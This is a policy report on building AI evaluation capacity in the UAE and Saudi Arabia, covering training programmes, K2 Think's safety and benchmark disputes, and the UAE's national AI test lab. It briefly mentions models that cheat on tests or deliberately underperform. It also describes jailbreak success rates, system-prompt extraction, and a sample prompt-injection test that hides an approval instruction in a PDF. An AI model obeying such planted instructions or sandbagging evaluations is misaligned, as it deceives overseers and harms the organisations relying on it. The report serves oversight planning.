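Few employers were advertising AI oversight jobs when the June 2024 class was looking for work. TQ Consulting collected AI job openings in the UAE from LinkedIn in October 2024 and sorted them by title. AI ethics and governance accounted for 2.4% of the openings, the smallest share of 15 categories. Data scientists and analysts made up 13.5%, AI engineers 12.6%, and AI researchers 4.8%.

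The survey is now two years old and has little direct information about evaluators. An ethics and governance post might involve writing policy or checking documents, while a company that wants someone to attack its models might advertise for an engineer. Still, the employers TQ Consulting interviewed reported shortages in data analysis, algorithm development and programming, but did not list testing. A student choosing a thesis topic in 2024 had little reason to expect that skill in evaluation would lead to a job in the UAE.

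The government has since ordered AI training on a much larger scale. MBZUAI (2026) says that it and the federal human resources authority are training 80,000 federal employees as "agentic AI experts", meaning experts in AI that carries out tasks on its own. A course this large can teach people to use AI but not to evaluate it, though some of the officials may learn to spot an agent that is going wrong.

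### How MBZUAI tests its own models

The university's Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) builds the K2 family of models. The institute opened in May 2025 and has offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris. Its staff are among the most plausible recruits for a state evaluator, because they can train and run large models and have tested their own for safety.

*K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes one such round of tests on K2 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. The team drew 100 cases from each of 23 public sets of safety tests and measured how often the model responded safely. MBZUAI researchers, including Baldwin, helped write one of the sets, Do-Not-Answer, in 2023.

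The results were uneven, and the team published the poor ones too. K2 Think behaved safely in 99% of cases in one test of harmful questions, but in only 47% when asked to help with cyberattacks. It protected its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions, in 35% of attempts to extract it. Familiar role-play jailbreaks worked more than half the time. The average across four areas was 75%. With only 100 cases per test, a score near 50% could be off by about ten points either way, but that wouldn't change the overall pattern.

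Cheng and colleagues acknowledged these weaknesses and said they were working on them, but they had already released the weights.

The next version did better. MBZUAI's post *K2 Think V2* (January 2026) reports that the new 70-billion-parameter model refused 89.5% of requests to write exploits, code that takes advantage of a security flaw. It scored above 97% in three broad areas and 83% in the fourth, which covered privacy and physical safety. The post's table rates the remaining risk in that fourth area as "Critical", but the text says the model performs "satisfactorily" there. An independent evaluator would have had to decide which description was right and whether a model with a critical risk should be released.

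The team also tested how the model handled questions specific to the region and its cultures. An evaluator in the Gulf could do this work better than AISI or CAISI because it could hire native Arabic speakers and people who know which local topics are likely to cause problems.

Most of these tests, however, measure whether a model refuses, and a dangerous-capability evaluation has to measure whether its help would work. A model might agree to write an exploit but produce useless code. For an open model like K2 Think, it matters more how much the model could help an attacker who has removed its refusals.

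The people who tested K2 Think could fill part of an evaluator's staff. They know how to run standard tests and compare models, and their experience training models would help with elicitation. They would need colleagues who can write private tests, isolate a dangerous agent and judge a biological protocol. MBZUAI's new biology division might eventually supply some of the people to judge protocols. The K2 Think paper has 31 authors, so even a few leaving for a state evaluator would be a noticeable loss to IFM.

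### The dispute over K2 Think

Claims about K2 Think's ability also drew criticism. MBZUAI launched the model with G42 in September 2025, and Cheng and colleagues ranked it first among open-source models in mathematics. It averaged 67.99% on four sets of competition problems, just above the 67.20% of GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model nearly four times its size.

When K2 Think was tested, a separate model wrote a plan for each problem, K2 Think produced three answers, and an outside model chose the best. Cheng and colleagues describe no such steps for the rival models. They also report K2 Think's scores without the plan and the extra attempts. Weighted in the same way, these scores average 63.6%, below GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek V3.1 and an Nvidia model the same size as K2 Think.

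The paper also misreports a coding result. According to its text, K2 Think scored 63.97% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, beating GPT-OSS 20B's 42.20%. But in its results table, GPT-OSS 20B scored 73.22%, and the 42.20% belongs to a different model.

DW reported that independent researchers called the model's performance overstated. A group at ETH Zurich objected, among other things, that the training data included some of the test questions, which can inflate a model's scores.

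MBZUAI did not mention the criticism when it released K2 Think V2, but it changed its methods. It said it had removed test questions from the new training data, and it had Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm, evaluate the model. These changes were sensible because the first paper's errors had all made K2 Think look better, and its authors were reporting on a product their employer was about to promote.

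### Training the evaluators and building the models

An evaluator that hired largely from MBZUAI would have to test MBZUAI's own models. Some of its staff would judge the work of their former supervisors, and might hope to return to the university for a PhD or a research job. More than 40 of MBZUAI's new PhD students in 2026 had earned their master's degrees there.

The conflict extends to the university's leadership. Eric Xing, MBZUAI's president, founded IFM and co-wrote the K2 Think paper. The chairman of the board, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, is also chief executive of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, as Middle East AI News noted. A safety team inside the university would report, directly or indirectly, to people with a strong interest in its models' success.

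The government could reduce the problem by housing the evaluator elsewhere, barring recent IFM staff from testing K2 models, and asking a foreign body to repeat some of the work. These are ordinary measures, but the country has so few qualified people that each exclusion would make the team noticeably smaller.

MBZUAI's openness also makes mistakes in its public work easier to catch, even if nobody in the UAE wants to look for them. It publishes the training data and code for its K2 models as well as the weights, so outsiders were able to compare K2 Think's training data with its test questions. They could not have done that with a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

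On 3 September 2026, MBZUAI launched K2 Horizon, a set of six open models with up to 375 billion parameters. IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, the download page for a compressed version of the largest model, lists 18 benchmark scores. They cover areas such as coding, science, factual accuracy and the use of software tools, but none measures refusals, resistance to jailbreaks or dangerous capabilities. MBZUAI may have run such tests without putting the results on that page.

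The largest K2 Horizon model is capable enough to be worth evaluating. It completed 70.2% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests how well an AI can use a computer's command line, compared with 77.9% for China's GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 scored higher on 14 of the 17 benchmarks for which IFM reports results for both models, mostly by modest margins. An evaluator could therefore start with existing cyber tests.

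A state evaluator could have affected the release only if it had received the weights before 3 September and MBZUAI had been willing to wait for the results.

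## KAUST and the Saudi state academies

KAUST is the nearest Saudi equivalent of MBZUAI, but it is older, larger and much less specialised. It opened in 2009 on the Red Sea coast as a postgraduate university. AI is part of one of its six main research areas. The others are energy, water, food, health and the environment. SDAIA and a growing number of state-backed academies train far more people than KAUST, mostly in short courses.

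### Students and staff at KAUST

KAUST had 1,851 students, 184 faculty members and 832 researchers and postdocs in November 2025, according to a general presentation by KAUST (2025). About 35% of the students, or roughly 650 people, were Saudi. The presentation does not give the Saudi share of the faculty or divide the students by subject. In March 2025 KAUST counted 974 research scientists and postdocs, so the research staff may have shrunk by about 15% in eight months, unless the two counts use different definitions.

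Saudis made up 41% of KAUST's 593 graduates in 2025, or about 243 people, according to the university's graduation announcement (KAUST, 2025). In 2026 they made up 37%, or 195 of 524 graduates, according to Arab News' *King Abdullah University graduates urged to turn knowledge into innovation* (2026).

The share may have been higher in 2024, when KAUST (2024) reported a record number of Saudi graduates. KAUST's presentation gives a Saudi share of 52% for the most recent ceremony, which was probably the 2024 one, since the figures date from November 2025 and that year's ceremony took place on 26 November.

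KAUST produces several times as many Saudi graduates as the 30 Emiratis who graduated from MBZUAI in 2026. Most of the Saudis presumably study something other than AI. KAUST has three academic divisions, and computing shares one of them with electrical engineering and mathematics. If that division supplied a third of the Saudi graduates, it would have produced about 65 in 2026. An evaluator that recruited one in ten of them would gain six or seven people a year and need seven or eight years to find 50 technical staff. That estimate is optimistic, since many of the 65 would know little about language models.

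KAUST is much stronger than MBZUAI at doctoral level, awarding 267 PhDs in 2025 to MBZUAI's 13. Even if only a fifth of KAUST's were in computing, it would have produced about four times as many computing PhDs as MBZUAI. But many of these graduates would be foreigners, so a Saudi evaluator would have to be willing to hire them and able to keep them in the country.

Neither KAUST's presentation nor its 2025 graduation announcement reports how many graduates work in AI, who employs them or how many stay in Saudi Arabia. The university probably knows some of this, because its alumni office asks graduates when they start work and how well their studies prepared them for the job market. The presentation profiles nine alumni, including directors at Meta and Yahoo and an official at the Saudi energy ministry, but they may not be typical because universities choose such examples to impress.

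Foreign graduates have reasons to leave. In a policy brief on skilled migration, Jamal, Shah and Shivakoti (2026) describe a trend of highly skilled foreigners leaving Saudi Arabia because they see no clear way to stay long term. Some come from families that have lived in the kingdom for generations. If an evaluator copied AISI's five-year residence rule for sensitive posts, some of the foreigners who qualified would already be planning to leave.

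### A master's degree for Interior Ministry staff

The Ministry of Interior gets AI specialists from KAUST more directly, by paying for its own employees to study there. Of the 2025 graduates, 66 received a Master of Engineering in AI through this route. All were already ministry employees, according to APP's *Ministry of Interior celebrates graduation of 66 employees from KAUST*. If all 66 were Saudi, they also explain why the Saudi share of graduates was higher in 2025 than in 2026, because without them the 2025 share drops from 41% to about 34%.

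One class of this size outnumbers the technical staff of a limited evaluator. The ministry also avoided competing for graduates by training its own employees. KAUST's *Preparing Saudi engineers for the Kingdom's future* reports that after the 2025 ceremony the second and third AI classes were studying alongside the first class of a similar master's in cybersecurity, and that KAUST was preparing more.

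KAUST's AI degree at King Fahd Security College teaches students to build predictive models that help the ministry make decisions, according to Arab News. Graduates are also supposed to train their colleagues to use AI. Students do practical projects and internships, but the published descriptions do not mention elicitation, red-teaming or test design. The cybersecurity degree may be closer to what an evaluator needs, especially for isolating dangerous AI agents.

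SDAIA or another state body could sponsor its own class and replace some of the coursework with testing. Borrowing the ministry's graduates would be quicker but more difficult, because the ministry has plans for them. The graduates also couldn't credibly judge AI systems that their own employer uses in policing.

### Research on testing and securing models

KAUST's main AI centre is its Center of Excellence for Generative AI, one of four centres the university created under a new strategy in 2023. KAUST describes the centre's work as basic research, training, and practical applications developed with industry. The centre's chair, Bernard Ghanem, leads a project on whether people can trust what generative AI produces. He told KAUST that the project tries to detect when a model's output is "hallucinated or misinformed" and to find the cause. It is also developing tools to spot false text, images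 and video and trace where they came from.

Some of these methods would help an evaluator, for example when a model invents a result and presents it as real. But most of a dangerous-capability evaluation is different work, because a model can give an attacker accurate instructions, which a tool that detects falsehoods would not flag.

KAUST's cybersecurity researchers work on problems closer to AISI's. KAUST's *Large Language Models* lists three groups: Cyber Security and Resilience Technology, a group led by Roberto Di Pietro, and Security Research Bearing Experimental Results. The last group's listed research topics include jailbreaks and prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. The group also lists work on malware analysis and language models. These lists don't show how well the attacks or defences worked, so an evaluator would have to read the papers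 and interview the researchers before treating them as a ready-made team.

Other researchers study why models behave as they do. KAUST's *Large Language Models* announced Lijie Hu's doctoral thesis, "Towards Usable and Useful Explainable AI", which covers methods for explaining the output of AI systems, including large language models. Such methods might help an evaluator tell whether a model that failed a task was unable to do it or deliberately underperformed.

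KAUST has an advantage over MBZUAI outside computing. For years it has had biologists and chemists, with their own shared laboratories, who could judge whether a model's instructions would work. KAUST also operates a supercomputer, Shaheen III, but a busy research university might not have room on it for long runs by dozens of agents.

### What SDAIA counts as training

SDAIA's figures are hundreds of times larger than KAUST's. The table compares two of SDAIA's counts. One is from Middle East AI News' *SDAIA trains 779,000 in data & AI skills*, which draws on the government's 2024 progress report. The other is from Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Leads Development Drive to Empower National Capabilities in Data and AI* (2026).

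| Category | 2024 report | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone trained | 779,000 | 1,563,983 |
| Specialists | 9,775 | 14,495, together with experts |
| Scientists and experts | 260 | no separate figure |
| Government leaders | 80 | 278 |

The total doubled in about a year and a half, while the number of specialists and experts rose by about 45%. They now make up 0.9% of the total, down from about 1.3%.

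Most of the people in the total probably took one introductory course, SAMAI ("One Million Saudis for Artificial Intelligence"). It is remote, free, in Arabic and open to every citizen, according to Okaz. Trainees learn the principles of AI and receive an SDAIA certificate after completing the required hours. Saudi Gazette (2025) reports that the course covers AI applications, ethics, and practical tools for business and daily life. Employees made up 70% of participants and students 30%.

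SAMAI's figures are hard to reconcile with SDAIA's total. Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia launches SAMAI 2 workforce AI initiative* reports that SAMAI trained 1.1 million people in 2025, but SDAIA's total rose by only 785,000 between the two counts. SAMAI started in September 2024, so the 1.1 million may include people whom SDAIA had already counted. If all 1.1 million are in the June 2026 total, SAMAI accounts for about 70% of it. The meaning of "trained" is also unclear, because Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Reaches One Million Citizens Trained in AI Through 'SAMAI' Initiative* describes the same million people as both "trained and certified" and "registrants".

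According to the 2024 report, SDAIA also gave "technical training" to more than 590,000 young people, including students and educators. That is three-quarters of everyone it had trained by then, so the category must include many beginners.

The 14,495 specialists and experts are more relevant to evaluation, but neither account explains what someone must study or pass to qualify. The number matters politically because the 2020 national AI strategy set a target of 20,000 data and AI specialists, and SDAIA has now reached 72% of it. The target gives SDAIA an incentive to define "specialist" broadly.

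The 260 scientists and experts in the earlier count look like the best recruits. They were one in every 3,000 people trained, and a limited evaluator would have needed nearly a fifth of them. SDAIA's newer figure combines them with the specialists. If the proportion stayed the same, there would be about 375 scientists and experts by June 2026, spread across all of data science and AI. Some are probably senior people who already have good jobs.

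### Professional badges

In 2026 SDAIA opened registration for its AI Professional Badges, a national scheme that assesses candidates' skills directly. Middle East AI News' *SDAIA opens AI professional badge registration* describes two tracks. AI engineers must show practical skill in developing models and systems, and data scientists must show that they can develop algorithms and draw conclusions from data. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *SDAIA Launches AI Badge Program to Build Saudi AI Talent* (2026) adds that the engineering badge covers deploying systems.

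A three-level assessment tests candidates' scientific knowledge, analytical ability and practical skills. An independent scientific committee supervises it, with members from universities, government and companies. When SDAIA announced the scheme in January, it planned assistant, associate and expert grades, and a third track for AI researchers. Registration opened without that track, and SDAIA has not announced a track for evaluators.

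This kind of badge tells an employer more than a certificate for finishing an online course. An engineering badge would be a reasonable minimum for a junior job at an evaluator, because the holder should be able to run a model and repair the software around it. It would not show whether the holder can uncover a model's hidden abilities or behavior. An exam for evaluators could give candidates a model that scores badly because it refuses half the questions, then ask them to work out its real ability. It could also check whether candidates notice when a test mistakenly reveals its answer in a file name.

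The main difficulty would be finding examiners. SDAIA can recruit plenty of professors who know what a good data scientist does, but very few people in the kingdom are likely to have run a dangerous-capability evaluation. Staff from AISI or a private testing firm could help write the first exam.

### What the academies teach

KAUST Academy, the university's training arm, has published unusually clear figures for its Specializations Program. It reports that 23,995 people applied, 5,065 went on to a placement test, 2,473 enrolled in the introductory course, 1,176 qualified for the advanced one and 290 graduated, or 1.2% of applicants. In a second account, KAUST also reports 290 graduates but says that 242 people completed the final summer phase.

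The graduates were spread over AI, cybersecurity, bioinformatics, energy and water, which would be about 58 people per field if they were split equally. The first three fields are useful to an evaluator, and the selection was demanding, so this may be the best pool of young recruits that any of the academies has produced.

KAUST Academy graduates are still near the start of their training. The AI course begins with mathematics for machine learning and programming in Python, according to KAUST Academy's *Artificial Intelligence*. Students who do well attend two in-person courses of a week each. Yanbu Industrial College's *KAUST Academy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), about two of its students who attended in January 2025, describes the training as 40 hours over five days. The summer programme lasts another eight weeks, so a graduate has had roughly ten weeks of intensive teaching, plus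 online study. That is enough to identify talented people and get them interested, but they would need further degrees or years of supervised work before they could test a frontier model.

SDAIA Academy gives fewer students more practical experience. In June 2026 it began training 215 students from 28 universities at SDAIA's headquarters in Riyadh, where they were to contribute to the authority's projects, according to Middle East AI News' *SDAIA trains 215 students from 28 universities*. SDAIA could easily turn some of these placements into evaluation work, such as rerunning published tests on an open Arabic model or reading transcripts. It has also started adding advanced camps to its programme, some on AI agents, according to SceneNow's *Over One Million Saudis Trained in AI Under SAMAI Initiative*. An evaluator needs people who understand agents, though a camp may teach only how to build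 them. Tuwaiq Academy, another state-backed school, runs bootcamps in programming and cybersecurity, and its better security graduates could learn to maintain an evaluator's test environments.

Much bigger programmes followed in September 2026 at LEAP, a technology conference in Riyadh. MCIT's *LEAP 2026 Sees Announcement of Global Initiatives, Academies to Empower National Capabilities* (2026) lists partnerships between the communications ministry and foreign companies. Microsoft's academy has a target of three million people by 2030, and ServiceNow's programme has a target of 1.2 million. The listed targets add up to about 4.5 million people, though many will surely take more than one course. This total excludes a promise to give a million students access to Google's Gemini.

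Most of the courses teach people to use AI or analyse data. The partner with the most relevant experience is Scale AI, an American company that produces training data and tests for AI models. Its programme is supposed to reach 100,000 people by 2030, but it teaches applied generative AI. A version in which Scale's staff taught 50 people to write and check difficult test questions would do more for oversight.

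Some training is only loosely connected with AI. In July 2026 the state's Human Resources Development Fund announced 3,000 places under the heading *Employment-Linked Training Programs Focused on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The programs also cover sales, marketing, accounting, insurance, tax, and health and safety, so not all 3,000 places are for AI specialists.

### The case for training so many people

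Mass training could plausibly help find talent for oversight. KAUST Academy chose 290 people from almost 24,000 applicants, and a country that introduces AI to a large share of its population should find talented people whom a small university programme would miss. Women made up about 63% of the academy's participants and 52% of SAMAI's, and some of these women may not have considered a technical career before.

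Officials who understand a little about AI will probably also make better use of an evaluator's findings than the White House seems to have made of CAISI's. The second phase of SAMAI is for staff in 11 Saudi ministries, including those for health, energy, finance and transport. A health official who has used an AI model regularly is more likely to ask whether it was tested in Arabic, or to report dangerous advice it gives a patient. The programme's stated aims are wider use of AI and higher productivity, but some of what it teaches could also help with oversight.

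The advantage of training many people depends on what happens to the best of them. KAUST Academy selects and trains them in stages, but its graduates then return to universities and workplaces across the kingdom. There is no sign of a further stage that would move the most promising graduates into AI evaluation. Without one, another million SAMAI certificates would do little to increase the number of people who can find a new jailbreak or write a cyber test that the newest models still fail.

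Counting trainees also rewards shorter and easier courses, which produce more certificates from the same budget, and someone who takes three courses may appear in three organisations' totals. The communications minister said in MCIT's *With HRH the Crown Prince's Support, Saudi Arabia Advances Global AI Standing* (2026) that the number of technology professionals had risen from 150,000 to more than 406,000. These may all be real people with useful skills, but an evaluation body with 50 good staff would be too small to affect any of these totals. The government could learn more by giving a few hundred of its AI specialists an unfamiliar model for a week and counting how many produced a sound report on it.

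### Competition between SDAIA and HUMAIN

If SDAIA set up an evaluator, it would compete with HUMAIN for many of the same people. The Public Investment Fund owns 51% of HUMAIN, and Saudi Aramco, the national oil company, completed its purchase of the other 49% in November 2026. Abdel Azim (2026) reports in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* that Aramco is putting in about $2.6 billion in cash this year and that both owners will also supply staff. Aramco's AI engineers would be good candidates for an evaluator because they have worked on industrial systems where mistakes are expensive.

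HUMAIN has also taken over the kingdom's best-known model, ALLaM, an Arabic language model that SDAIA had promoted through a competition that attracted more than 200 research teams. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) describes ALLaM as now one of HUMAIN's products. To test it, SDAIA would therefore need either to keep some of the people with inside knowledge of the model or to ask HUMAIN for help.

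SDAIA's and HUMAIN's announcements don't give salaries, so it is hard to say which pays more. SDAIA has financial and administrative independence and answers directly to the prime minister, which may allow it to pay above normal government rates, as AISI does. HUMAIN may be able to offer shares as well as salaries. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, wants to list the company in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029, according to Semafor's *HUMAIN prepares to go public* (2026). An engineer who joined before a successful listing could make far more than a civil servant.

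Much of HUMAIN's known hiring has little to do with testing. In September Amin was looking for people with management consulting and finance experience to prepare the listing. Several of his first senior executives came from telecoms, including George Nazi, who had most recently worked at the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence (TelecomTV's *Telecom vets join Tareq Amin at Saudi's new AI venture*). The Org's company directory page, *HUMAIN*, lists a total staff of 501 to 1,000. If that is about right, even a modest in-house safety team at HUMAIN would compete directly with a 50-person evaluator.

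HUMAIN may also add to the supply of technical talent. In November 2026 it announced its own academy, with separate tracks for executives, non-technical professionals, technical staff and students (Alhamawi, 2026, *Humain targets Saudi Arabia's AI skills gap with hands-on training*). Its planned venture capital fund will back companies that agree to use Saudi data centres or bring staff to the kingdom (Semafor, *Saudi AI firm HUMAIN to launch giant global VC fund this year*). Some of the staff who move could later work for an evaluator, if the rules allowed it to hire foreigners.

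HUMAIN has influence at KAUST too. Amin is a trustee of the university, as are Aramco's chief executive and the communications minister. A KAUST team that tested ALLaM would be examining a product whose maker has a seat on the university's board, though this does not mean that the trustees interfere with research.

SDAIA's badges could make its own recruitment harder, because they give HUMAIN and other employers a reliable way to identify the country's most capable engineers. An evaluator that paid for its employees' training would need to require them to stay for a few years, as ADNOC does.

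## The UAE's National AI Test and Validation Lab

The UAE already has a lab for testing AI systems. On 4 May 2026 the UAE Cyber Security Council announced the National AI Test and Validation Lab together with Cisco, an American maker of networking equipment, and Open Innovation AI, a UAE software company. Emircom, an Emirati IT contractor, is also involved. The Council governs the lab, which is in Abu Dhabi according to Digital Watch's *UAE launches national AI security lab for certification and cyber resilience*. Open Innovation AI (2026) said the lab was already operating when it was announced.

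The lab is open to federal and local government bodies, banks, hospitals, and operators of energy, telecoms and other critical infrastructure. UAE-based developers can also use it to show that a model meets national requirements before they put it on the market.

### The six areas of assessment

The announcement describes each of the six areas in only a short phrase, so the table illustrates them with a hypothetical test by the lab of an AI agent that helps officials check food import applications. Abu Dhabi has such a system, though the lab may never have tested it.

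| Area | A possible test of the import agent |
|---|---|
| Model security | Submit misspelt or contradictory applications and see whether the answers stay sound |
| Threat defence | Hide an instruction to approve the shipment in an importer's PDF |
| Data integrity | Pose as one importer and ask for a competitor's prices |
| Supply-chain security | Check that nobody has altered the model's weights |
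| Agent autonomy | See whether the agent issues a permit that an official should have approved |
| Regulatory compliance | Compare the system and its records with UAE rules on AI, cloud services and cybersecurity |

Five of these areas involve examining the system itself, so the lab is more than a paperwork auditor.

The lab also aims to assess systems against four sets of international standards. ISO 42001 sets out how an organisation should manage its AI, through policies, assigned responsibilities and regular reviews. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide. Both concern the organisation more than the model. MITRE ATLAS catalogues methods for attacking AI systems, and OWASP, a software security nonprofit, publishes lists of common weaknesses in language models and agents. Testers can use either as a source of attacks to try. None of the four defines a level of ability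 at which a model becomes too dangerous to release.

Dangerous-capability evaluations don't clearly belong to any of the six areas. The "model security" area includes safety and might cover a few of them. Most of the programme protects organisations that use AI systems from attackers, leaks and mistakes, and little of it protects the public from people who misuse a capable model.

### The certification mark

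Systems that pass receive a national certification mark. The announcement includes no passing score, no expiry date for the certification and no rule for updates to certified models. The lack of an update rule matters most for agents, because a new version of the underlying model can suddenly change an agent's behaviour.

Mohamed Al-Kuwaiti, who heads the Council, wants the lab to help secure every AI model and agent in use in the UAE economy. But the partners did not announce any requirement to apply for the mark or any penalty for failing. A bank could apparently still use an agent that failed, unless its regulator objected. The Council could presumably use its national cybersecurity policy to make certification compulsory for sensitive uses. That would give the lab more influence over a reluctant developer than AISI or CAISI has.

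### Tens of thousands of agents

The lab aims to analyse tens of thousands of AI agents a year. Abed Benaichouche, the chief executive of Open Innovation AI, expects "tens to hundreds of thousands".

There may well be that many agents to test, because agents are now easy to make. In October 2025 Abu Dhabi launched a platform that lets every government employee build AI tools without writing code, according to the emirate's Department of Government Enablement (2025). Benaichouche also wants to test systems continuously, so the total may include the same agent several times.

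The table shows what these volumes would mean for a lab with 50 technical staff, the figure in the checklist, if each person worked 220 eight-hour days a year and spent all of that time testing agents.

| Agents a year | Time per agent with 50 staff | Staff needed at one day per agent | Staff needed at one week per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.8 hours | 45 | 227 |
| 100,000 | 53 minutes | 455 | 2,273 |
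| 200,000 | 26 minutes | 909 | 4,545 |

MBZUAI's first five classes had 456 graduates in total. All of them would have to work at the lab to give each of 100,000 agents one day of attention a year.

The lab therefore has to automate most of its testing, and the partners say it will. In automated red-teaming, a program sends an agent a large set of prepared attacks, often with variations written by a language model. A second program grades the responses and flags the failures for a person to examine. If software cleared 95% of 100,000 agents and staff spent a day on each of the remaining 5,000, the reviews would take only 23 people. Many agents also run on the same few models, so the lab could test each model thoroughly once and then focus on the tools and permissions that differ between agents. The volume target is therefore realistic, but it doesn't indicate how many experts the lab has.

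The risk comes from the 95,000 agents that no person would look at. Automated tests are good at finding known weaknesses, but they can miss problems such as the refusals and cheating that AISI found. The lab could measure how much its software misses by examining a random sample by hand. At 10,000 agents a year, examining one in every hundred for a week each would occupy two or three people. The lab could also put deliberately flawed agents through its tests and count how many receive the mark.

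### The lab and the checklist

The table applies the checklist for evaluators to the lab's launch announcement.

| Function | What the announcement contains |
|---|---|
| Staff | No headcount, and no indication of whether the testers work for the Council or its suppliers |
| Pay | Nothing |
| Access | An offer to test UAE developers' models before release, but no agreement with a foreign developer |
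| Own tests | Two commercial testing products, but no tests written by the lab |
| Compute | Nvidia chips, in an unstated quantity |
| Published results | No results, no names of certified or rejected systems, and no promise to publish either |

Readers wouldn't expect a launch announcement to include salaries, and a new lab has few results to report, but the partners could easily have promised to publish methods and failures. Without that information, the public would have to trust the lab completely to rely on its mark.

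NYU Abu Dhabi has agreed to run workshops and research projects with the Council and to help build a "strong talent pipeline" in cybersecurity, which could supply the security engineers that an evaluator needs. The lab's place in government may change. The UAE has put AI, data and cybersecurity under a new Cabinet-level authority, according to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Advances Agentic AI Agenda With Federal Framework for Ministries*.

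The size of the gap depends on what the lab is testing.

The lab was designed to test enterprise agents, and the talent gap for this work is small. A bank can give testers full access to its agent, the likely attacks are well known, and commercial tools cover many of them. The lab mainly needs enough people to check the tools' results and try attacks in Arabic.

**Domestic models.** The lab should also have easy access to these models, because many of the weights are public. It could start with existing cyber tests, but it would need biologists and experienced security researchers to evaluate dangerous capabilities, and the announcement mentions neither. It would also have to be willing to publish a bad score for a model from a state university or a G42 company.

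**Foreign frontier models.** The gap is widest for these models. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the lab can test an unreleased model or switch off a developer's filters. It can still test an Emirati agent that runs on one of OpenAI's models, for example by hiding instructions in a document. That would show whether the agent is safe to use in a ministry, but it would reveal very little about what the underlying model could do for a skilled attacker. The lab could not check the weights of a closed model, so it would have to accept the developer's word for one of its six areas.

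### Suppliers that also build AI

The lab uses two testing products, Cisco's AI Defense and Open Innovation AI's OI AI Security. Open Innovation AI also supplies the software that manages the lab's computing. The company has been involved since at least April 2025, when Open Innovation AI (2025) announced that it would set up security testing labs for the Council and promote AI training.

Both companies sell to the organisations whose systems the lab will certify. A bank whose system failed could reasonably conclude that the quickest way to pass would be to buy the product used to test it. Cisco also has an interest in OpenAI's success, as one of its partners in Stargate UAE.

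The Council and Open Innovation AI have since become developers themselves, launching a cybersecurity model they had built together in September 2026, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. It analyses vulnerabilities and code, helps investigate incidents and assesses security patches. Open Innovation AI trained it on its own platform with proprietary security data. The model is meant to assist human experts, and organisations can run it on private systems.

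A model that helps defenders find vulnerabilities may also help attackers find them, so this one is a strong candidate for a dangerous-capability evaluation. Al Bayan's account gives no test scores and does not mention the lab. If the lab did assess the model, the lab's governor and its main software supplier would be assessing their own work. An outside evaluator such as AISI could assess the model instead.

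The Council also works with companies it might have to criticise. Al Bayan's *مجلس الأمن السيبراني و"Core42" و"مايكروسوفت" تعزز أمن البرمجيات* (2026) describes its work with Microsoft and Core42, a G42 company, to improve software security. Cybersecurity agencies everywhere cooperate with large technology firms because the firms see many attacks first. This cooperation becomes a problem when the same officials also decide whether a partner's product deserves a national mark.

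### OpenAI as a supplier to the government

On 2 November 2026 Abu Dhabi entities signed four agreements with OpenAI. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026) sets out their terms:

- The Abu Dhabi government will translate some of its policies and regulations into a form that AI systems can read, so that the systems can help officials with permits and certificates.
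- ADNOC will use OpenAI's models throughout its operations, with help from Inception42, a G42 subsidiary.
- Mubadala will use them to analyse investments and assess risks, also with Inception42.
- Inception42 and OpenAI will spend five years promoting OpenAI's models in government, business and education.

The permit project is the most relevant to oversight because it puts a foreign company's model inside a regulator. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the project is already running on food imports. Each assessment links to the rule behind it, and officials make the final decisions. These safeguards are useful because an official can look up the rule and see whether the model has misread it, if the caseload leaves time.

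The project is still small. Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026) points out that it has only one pilot so far and that the government has not said how many other services will follow.

Even so, the agreements give Abu Dhabi reasons to avoid a quarrel with OpenAI. If the lab found a serious flaw in an OpenAI model, a warning could interrupt work at a regulator, the state oil company and a sovereign investor at once. Abu Dhabi also has a financial stake in another leading developer through its AI investment fund, MGX, which co-led a funding round for Anthropic in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026).

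A large customer also has bargaining power, which AISI and CAISI mostly lack. Abu Dhabi could have made a five-year partnership conditional on early access to new models for the lab's staff. Gulf News' account, which comes from the state news agency, includes no such condition. OpenAI runs the models on chips inside the UAE, a service it has offered local customers since August 2026, according to Middle East AI News. This keeps the government's data in the country but doesn't help the lab much, because OpenAI still controls the models.

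### The case for borrowed tools

Buying the first set of tools was probably sensible, because few people in the UAE have experience writing original tests. If the Council had waited until it could build everything itself, ministries and banks would have deployed thousands of agents in the meantime without national testing. Most of those agents face the same common attacks as agents elsewhere, and a supplier with many customers should hear about a new attack sooner than a small lab.

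Working with commercial tools can also prepare staff to write new ones. Someone who spends a year examining flagged agents will learn which attacks work, when the grading software makes mistakes and which weaknesses it never finds.

The argument is much weaker for a lab that never gets past this stage. Developers can buy the same products and adjust their systems until they pass, so the mark mostly shows that they own the product. A lab that relies on a supplier's engineers to run the tests will also find it hard to change supplier. The Council could guard against both problems by requiring its own employees to write a growing share of the tests each year and by keeping those tests secret. It could start with free tools such as AISI's Inspect, which would at least let it check Cisco's and Open Innovation AI's results.

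### Half of the federal government in two years

The lab opened just as demand for testing was about to rise sharply. In April 2026 the UAE announced that AI agents would take over 50% of federal government sectors, services and operations within two years. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the agents are supposed to make decisions and carry them out on their own.

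The first four agents, launched in May, handle procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support, according to Dubai Media Office. In June, 50 federal bodies began 90-day sprints to build their own, as Middle East AI News reports. In November, the Cabinet approved a full strategy and FedAI, a shared platform for government agents, with 17 companies as its first partners. The targets include halving the time government work takes and running at least 90% of the agents on secure government infrastructure, according to *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026).

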